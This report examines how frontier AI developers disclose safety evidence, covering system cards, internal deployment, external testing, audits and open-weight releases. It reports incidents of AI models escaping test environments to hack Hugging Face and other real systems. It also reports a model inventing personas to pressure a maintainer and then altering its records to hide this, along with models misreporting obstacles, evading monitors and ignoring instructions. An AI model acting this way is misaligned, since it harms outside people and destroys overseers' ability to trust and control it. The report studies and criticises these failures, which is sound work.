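Developers still publish sample material less often than scores, though it can be very useful. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added examples of the model's written reasoning. They were meant to show the difference between a model that only thinks about how testers will grade it and one that acts on those thoughts to undermine the test, a difference that a percentage alone would not have made clear.

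### Reasons for a verdict

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the most elaborate argument. The company publishes these reports separately from its system cards. The chapter on misalignment makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it were wrong. Readers can accept one claim and reject another, which is much more useful than a verdict of "low risk". Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

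But even a detailed argument can leave the decisive point unclear. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A few days before he wrote, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold requires progress to double, so METR's central estimate falls just below it and its upper estimate well above it.

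Anthropic can answer that faster research doesn't cross the threshold if other obstacles keep overall progress from speeding up. That answer would be more convincing if the company had stated beforehand how it would use an estimate like METR's to decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

OpenAI most recently concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, two and a half months after finding that GPT-6 Astra did not. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company also reported several problems in the summary at the front of the system card. The new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and their jailbreak resistance was worse in testing. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for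 reporting the problems plainly but doubted that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

### Changes made after testing

A system card is only useful if its tests apply to the model that people can use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model can change in the weeks before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

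The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so users probably would not have noticed the gap. The gap still mattered because the model's own refusals are a second layer of protection if somebody gets past the filters. Testing improved the product in this case. Developers should also name the exact version behind each score, since "GPT-6.2 Astra" referred to different versions in October and November.

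Developers also correct their own cards after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health test because it had run the test with the wrong settings. Anthropic removed a quotation from its Mythos Preview card after one day because the words had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures labelled with the wrong model name.

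Most of these mistakes were minor, and a dated change log is far better than a silent edit. But journalists and customers read a card mainly in the first few days after its release, so a correction three weeks later reaches fewer of them. Customers also can't wait for it before deciding whether to adopt the model.

### Models used only inside the company

Companies make most of their disclosures when they release a model, but a model can do harm before then. An unreleased model may write code for the company's own systems, generate training data for its successors or help with safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work.

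OpenAI's Astra card has less than a page on internal deployment, compared with about 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that it monitors the model and encrypts saved copies of it. Before making Astra widely available to employees as a coding agent, the company required it to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI doesn't say there how many employees had access or how long they had been using the model.

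Anthropic discloses more. Its August report covers unreleased models, including one labeled "Model 2", and describes how the company reviews a model before using it internally. An appendix explains how Anthropic monitors that use and where the monitoring falls short.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a standard set of disclosures. They would apply it to any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining key systems, even if customers can use the model too. This closes a loophole, because a public release would not end the duty to explain what the model does internally. The proposal has four categories:

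| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on AI-research benchmarks, any large lead over public models, and their share of the company's computing power for running models |
| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
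| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls exist, how hard staff have tried to defeat them, and how the models do on alignment tests |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, who has access, what staff do about worrying behaviour, and how often the company reviews its rules |

Companies already publish some information about how they use their own models in AI development. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, and that they had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. These statements show that models are doing development work, but not how much of that work people check.

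In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. The latest system cards contained little about how dangerous those models were. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach High for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

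### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. They damaged an outside organisation's security when they had no system card and the usual protections for customers were not in place.

OpenAI's later disclosures came in several steps:

- **During the summer,** it cited the incident as one reason for pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.
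- **On 1 September,** OpenAI said that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.
- **On 3 September,** it described stricter controls on training and testing in the Astra card, and attributed them to weaknesses that the incident had exposed.
- **On 9 September,** it revised the card to explain how one of its alignment tests related to the incident and to Astra's training.

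The claim that public safeguards would have stopped the attack is meant to reassure, and it does reassure customers. But it also implies that OpenAI had protected outsiders less well from a model it was testing than from a model on sale. Because system cards appear only at release, when the stronger protections begin, a reader would expect the opposite.

The new test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it attacks something outside its permitted targets. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card gives a somewhat higher figure for Sol on a very similar test.

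Astra's score of zero deserves more caution. After an embarrassing failure, a company will naturally train its next model to avoid repeating it, and the model may learn to avoid that situation without becoming safer in others. OpenAI acknowledged this in its revision of 9 September, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The incident became public partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company would have had much more control over when and how to disclose it. Regular reports on internal models would be most valuable for incidents that affect only the developer.

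### Which omissions are justified

Developers have three serious reasons to withhold information, and each justifies less than they actually leave out.

Misuse is the strongest reason to leave details out of a system card. A full set of questions and answers about weapons, a working jailbreak or a description of exactly what a monitor misses could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models could also exploit such details. Developers should keep this material private, at least until they have fixed the weakness. SecureBio published its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the release, when OpenAI had already dealt with the problem. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing the number of questions in a test, the confidence interval around a score or how well human experts performed, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify leaving those out.

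If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering the answers, which makes the test useless. Developers can therefore reasonably keep nearly all of their questions secret. They could still publish one example with dangerous details blacked out, as OpenAI has done. STREAM also gives credit when a company withholds sensitive details but lets a third party confirm them, so a developer can keep those details secret without lowering its score.

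Trade secrets matter most for internal models. The share of computing power a company gives to its own research could reveal its strategy, and news of a large increase might push competitors to hurry. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators or auditors the exact figures in confidence and publishing only a summary, sometimes after a delay. To limit the burden on companies, they would ask for new benchmark scores only after a major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

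This seems a fair compromise for computing power and research methods. It's a much weaker reason for a company not to disclose whether it is using a model internally that is considerably more dangerous than anything it sells. That fact gives competitors little to copy, and it reached the press in November anyway.

Some information is embarrassing, such as how rarely a person checks an AI system's changes to the training code. Charnock and colleagues admit that no form of disclosure can remove the risk to a company's reputation, but they argue that companies still benefit from finding such problems early. METR's David Rein, for instance, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses that the company might otherwise have learned about from an incident.

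None of these reasons explains why, as Reed and colleagues found, every report fails to state what evidence would overturn its verdict. Developers might reply that the science is too immature for fixed numbers, and Anthropic has struggled to define its threshold for automated research. Even so, developers could publish a provisional standard before testing and explain any later change. A company that changed its standard after seeing a bad result would then at least have to do so publicly.

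## Testing by outsiders before release

Outsiders can check some of what system cards leave out, but before a release they need the developer's permission. The developer decides who tests the model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, and often has a say in what the testers publish.

People use "external review" for three different jobs:

- **Running new tests.** An external evaluator gets access to the model and tries its own tasks on it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.
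- **Checking the developer's tests.** A reviewer studies the developer's results and reasoning, ideally with the unpublished evidence, and judges whether they support the developer's verdict.
- **Auditing compliance.** An auditor checks whether the company did what its safety framework promises. This takes records and interviews more than access to a model.

Outsiders have so far mostly tested models rather than reviewed safety evaluations. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had identified external evaluators for the flagship models of four of the nine companies it covered, but it recorded no independent review of safety evaluations at any of them. The latter finding is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because METR had already published reviews of three of Anthropic's risk reports.

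### Who tests for whom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Among the private evaluators, METR specialises in autonomy and AI research, Apollo Research in deception, SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded for the June flagships, based partly on the companies' survey answers.

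| Developer and model | External evaluators | Deepest access | Who publishes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Pre-release versions, with full written reasoning for alignment tests | Evaluators, after company review; Anthropic adds a summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only model; written reasoning for those who need it | Evaluators, with OpenAI's approval for pre-release results |
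| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Google DeepMind, in its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Helpful-only model | Not specified |

A long list of outside partners can make a company's model seem more independently tested than it was. Four of Meta's eight partners worked on biosecurity, including threat modelling and experiment design, which is different from independently testing the finished model.

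xAI's card for Grok 4.1 named no external evaluators. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous abilities, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Some of this had changed since the previous round of the index, in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute found then that Google DeepMind had used outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro but hadn't named them, and it found no outside testing at Meta. xAI said that unnamed evaluators had worked with a helpful-only Grok 4 for more than five weeks. Z.ai said that a Chinese state research academy had tested GLM-4.6 without query limits and could publish freely. Those were the most generous terms of any company on paper, but Z.ai described the subject of the tests only as "general safety issues".

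OpenAI has used a similar group of outside testers for its newer models. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, after skipping GPT-5.5 for lack of staff. AISI and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. METR also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. DeepSeek has now commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI, which published it about three months after the tested version came out.

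### Time, access and money

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outsider was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind had allowed between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many evaluators get much less time. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Three days is very short for testing autonomous agents because a single run can take more than a day. Runs took between 10 and 34 hours in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026.

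Access also differs in depth. Google DeepMind's testers got the model with its filters off but its safety training intact, so refusals could still have lowered its scores. No company reported letting testers fine-tune these flagships without safety checks or directly access their weights or internal activity, the two deeper kinds of access the survey listed.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evaluators higher query limits than ordinary customers get. These limits matter most in tests for rare behaviour, which may take thousands of runs to appear.

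If a developer logs an outside test, the questions could leak into training data. Google DeepMind said it kept no logs, and OpenAI offers to turn off logging on request when technically feasible.

Developers pay most private testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, and some decline. It named only AISI, CAISI and METR as having neither financial ties nor material commercial dependence, which implies that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular have one or both. Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator may still want another contract. OpenAI's list of outside testers for GPT-5 included a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

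The rules on publication probably matter more than the money. Once a model is public, OpenAI's evaluators can test it like anyone else and publish what they like, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from the period before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system card, as Google DeepMind does over its model card. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported only its own high-level summaries of the findings, so readers can't tell whether an evaluator would have put them more strongly.

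Finally, an outside test may come too late to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal use had begun, while Meta said it completed its tests of Muse Spark before broad internal use. OpenAI's timing is tolerable for a danger like bioweapons, since its employees are unlikely to carry out an attack. It makes much less sense for loss of control, where the worry is what a model might do to the company's own systems.

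### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Outside testers can also be competitors. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so they would not interfere with the tests.

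OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models. On OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but got more answers wrong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, though it thought o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude overall.

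A rival developer has the skill to run safety tests and little reason to be lenient. But each company had developed its tests on its own models, so the scores don't support a precise ranking. The models were also already on sale, so no release depended on the results.

### Government testing

CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after release. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and officials can test them in classified facilities, which a private evaluator could hardly offer.

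*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated the agreements they signed in 2024. A day earlier, other reports said the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance before new models could be released.

NIST describes CAISI's work as a source of voluntary improvements, but the government soon imposed mandatory restrictions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export-control rules, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute wrote that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Even so, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 on general release by November.

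Outsiders can't easily judge whether these decisions were right. NIST's announcement doesn't list the models that CAISI tested or specify what result would count as too dangerous, and the White House's framework for evaluating models isn't public. OpenAI says that some findings by CAISI and AISI stay internal because the institutes prefer it. Secrecy is reasonable for details of weapons or working exploits but harder to defend for the standard itself, because companies can't prepare for a standard they don't know and the public can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

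### Reviews of the developers' own arguments

METR has done most of the known outside reviews of developers' safety arguments, mainly for Anthropic. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR found the evidence reasonably complete and the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, it reviewed the unredacted text of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

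The next review was less favourable. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not say that the risk was high, but a developer's verdict of "very low" is much less credible if an informed reader finds the argument for it unconvincing.

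METR's deepest review ran from August to October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell model use.

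METR estimated that Anthropic's models have gained 1.9 times as fast on a combined set of benchmarks since October 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz used this estimate against Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, so the figure somewhat overstates AI's contribution.

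METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a view that does not appear in Anthropic's own documents.

However, readers can't retrace METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list many of the affected topics. This is a decent compromise, but it requires the public to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

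*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a more limited review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

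Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk that AI agents inside a company start operating outside its control. METR also spent six unpaid days investigating at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### From reviews to audits

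None of these METR reviews checks whether a company kept to its whole safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors routinely check this, with secure access to confidential information. Auditors would examine the company as well as its models, including internal deployment, information security and how executives make safety decisions. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

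Because some audits justify more confidence than others, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The peak of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
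| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale makes it harder to pass off a week of testing through an API as an audit. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and data on computing power, but it covered one kind of risk at one company.

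Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major new release. This would be awkward for developers that release models every few weeks, but an assessment of a model from a few months ago is little guide to the current one. METR published its review of the mid-July models in November, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

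Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if companies had to hire auditors. The paper recommends a separate body to oversee the auditors, which would partly address this possible conflict of interest. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

### The AISI incident

Testing can itself be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that an AI agent in a hacking test was trying to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

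AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

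The rates are less reliable than they look because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. But AISI said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

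AISI accepted part of the blame. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has since tightened its control of internet access.

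In its first statement, published in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. At the end of August, Anthropic promised a closer analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and pointed out that AISI had deliberately provided internet access.

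AISI and Anthropic both published more in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic's own assessment was much harsher than its first statement, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

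### What outsiders found that developers had missed

Anthropic was already investigating similar incidents of its own. On 30 July, it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

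At first Anthropic said the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. By September, it thought Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way towards that belief. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

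Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Agents did not coordinate or try to hide evidence in any of Anthropic's four cases, although AISI had seen both behaviors in a test of only 122 runs.

This is probably the best argument for outside testing. AISI set up a situation that Anthropic had not, and got a result that a huge search of the company's own records had missed, even though it had no more staff or better access than Anthropic. The same case shows why developers may become more cautious about access. Anthropic now sets security requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. After two mishaps in outsiders' test environments, such requirements are sensible, as long as companies don't use them to keep critics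 out.

An evaluator that turns down fees still isn't fully independent. METR is funded by donations, but it needs companies to provide models and tokens, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. Nobody can measure how much this softens what evaluators write. If a developer vetoed a damaging review, the public might never learn of it.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, but METR and AISI have still published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies that hosted them. This dependence seems to have limited what evaluators can test more than how honestly they report it. They often get only a few days or are restricted to one kind of risk, and they can't test a closed model before release unless its developer invites them. This puts companies that allow more outside testing at a disadvantage, because outsiders find embarrassing problems at Anthropic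 and OpenAI that they have had no chance to look for at xAI.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. But a company can still refuse to be audited at all, unless a law or a large customer requires it.

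## What open-weight developers test and publish

A developer can keep outside testers away from a closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it. The developer also loses most of its control over misuse, so it has a harder question to answer when it tests the model before release.

### Why a download changes the test

The developer of a closed model mainly needs to know whether the model is safe while its safeguards are running. That question is much less useful for open weights, because users can train the refusals out of their copies or remove them by abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that leads the model to refuse. The developer can't see what people do with their copies and can't recall them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting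 risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Users who download the weights get only the protection from training, which they can undo.

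A developer therefore needs to know what its model could do after a determined person had altered it. But even a capable altered model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Defenders of open releases argue that the right measure is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

The second term covers what attackers can already do with search engines, existing open models and closed models they manage to jailbreak. This is a good argument for releasing a model weaker than one anybody can already download. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

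When a new open model is compared with those already available, the baseline can rise quickly. ExploitBench tests how far models can exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and 32 percent for Kimi K3. Z.ai then reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Kimi K3 scored only eight points higher than a model people could already download, but the best score among these open models more than doubled in the 73 days between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3's weights. A fixed baseline, like the ones some closed developers use for biology, would show the whole increase.

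The baseline should also include only what attackers can get. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, but Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. If GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at this kind of work, its release made a large difference to criminals, even though a stronger model already existed.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, in August 2025. Before the release, it tested a version of the larger model that its researchers had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning.

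OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it to perform better at dangerous tasks. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges and gave it coding tools. Few attackers could have matched this effort, because the researchers had OpenAI's own training methods and expertise.

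The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. The researchers also compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, they thought gpt-oss might add to what open models could do, but only slightly. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model was below High, and the company released gpt-oss.

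This design addresses the right question. The comparison was also strict, because existing open models came close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests without any malicious training. But the conclusion depended on OpenAI's thresholds and tests, and reviewing the method does not replicate the experiment. The study also covered only the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

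No later open-weight release seems to have had a public test of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what leading open developers reported about the safeguards on ten models released in 2025. Six of the models came with some account of data curation, which can mean keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The accounts for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 were only one to three sentences long. The developers generally did not report tests against tampering.

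Government testers haven't filled this gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) states that the centre did not test any version with the model's own safeguards removed. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

A developer that repeated OpenAI's study today would also struggle to reach the same conclusion. OpenAI could point out that its model was weaker than o3, but the best open models of 2026 match closed models released long after o3, so their developers would need another argument for safety.

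### What each developer publishes

Open-weight developers often report content-safety scores, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or avoids offensive answers. These scores are useful to a business that wants to put a chatbot on its website. They are poor evidence about catastrophic risk, because an attacker can remove the refusals and a model may refuse an openly criminal request but do the same task when it is described differently.

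CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working exploits step by step. A company that published only the first result would make its model look much safer than it is.

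The table shows what the developers have published about catastrophic risk and who else has tested their models. The entries for Alibaba and Mistral come from the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 index, and the entry for Meta comes from the institute's late 2025 comparison.

| Developer and model | Developer's own documents | Tests or reviews by others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Study of a maliciously fine-tuned version | Three groups reviewed the method |
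| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Cyber scores and a warning in the model card | CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Irregular, Anthropic, Epoch AI |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Technical report published with the weights | UK AISI and CAISI, on cyber |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | No dangerous-capability results at launch | CAISI, UK AISI, and Concordia AI for DeepSeek |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No weapons or cyber results | None found |
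| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No weapons or cyber results | None found |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Weapons tests mentioned without methods or a verdict | None found |

Meta described its biology tests in much more detail for Muse Spark, a closed model, than for Llama 4, which anyone can download. The detail matters more for Llama 4, because Meta can still add safeguards to Muse Spark but not to copies of Llama 4 that people have already downloaded.

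The United States has few newer open-weight models. The House committee found that the country has none that can compete with Chinese models on price and performance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions Cisco's Antares models, but these are specialised tools for finding vulnerabilities in code.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai has gone further than other Chinese developers in treating the release of model weights as a safety decision. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. A Concordia AI researcher thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai released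 the weights on 28 August, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Z.ai acknowledges in the model card's "Emergent Cyber Capability" section that the model's hacking skills grew faster than the company expected. The table gives Z.ai's figures, as quoted by Cornelißen.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
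| ExploitGym, with two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, with six hours | 39 | 130 |

On CyberGym, Z.ai's figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was behind both at turning flaws into attacks. Publishing these results was an improvement on Z.ai's disclosure for GLM-5.2. CAISI noted that the company had reported no results of its own for that model on cyber capability, safeguards or the hijacking of AI agents.

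Outside tests suggest that the delay did little to make the model hard to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust open models. But anyone can check their result on GLM-5.3, which is seldom true of a company's results on its own closed model.

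The cybersecurity evaluator Irregular reached a similar conclusion. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the released model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to support what it had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. This use of remembered code could inflate scores on tests such as CyberGym, which use flaws in real software. Closed models also use remembered code, so the problem affects comparisons in both directions.

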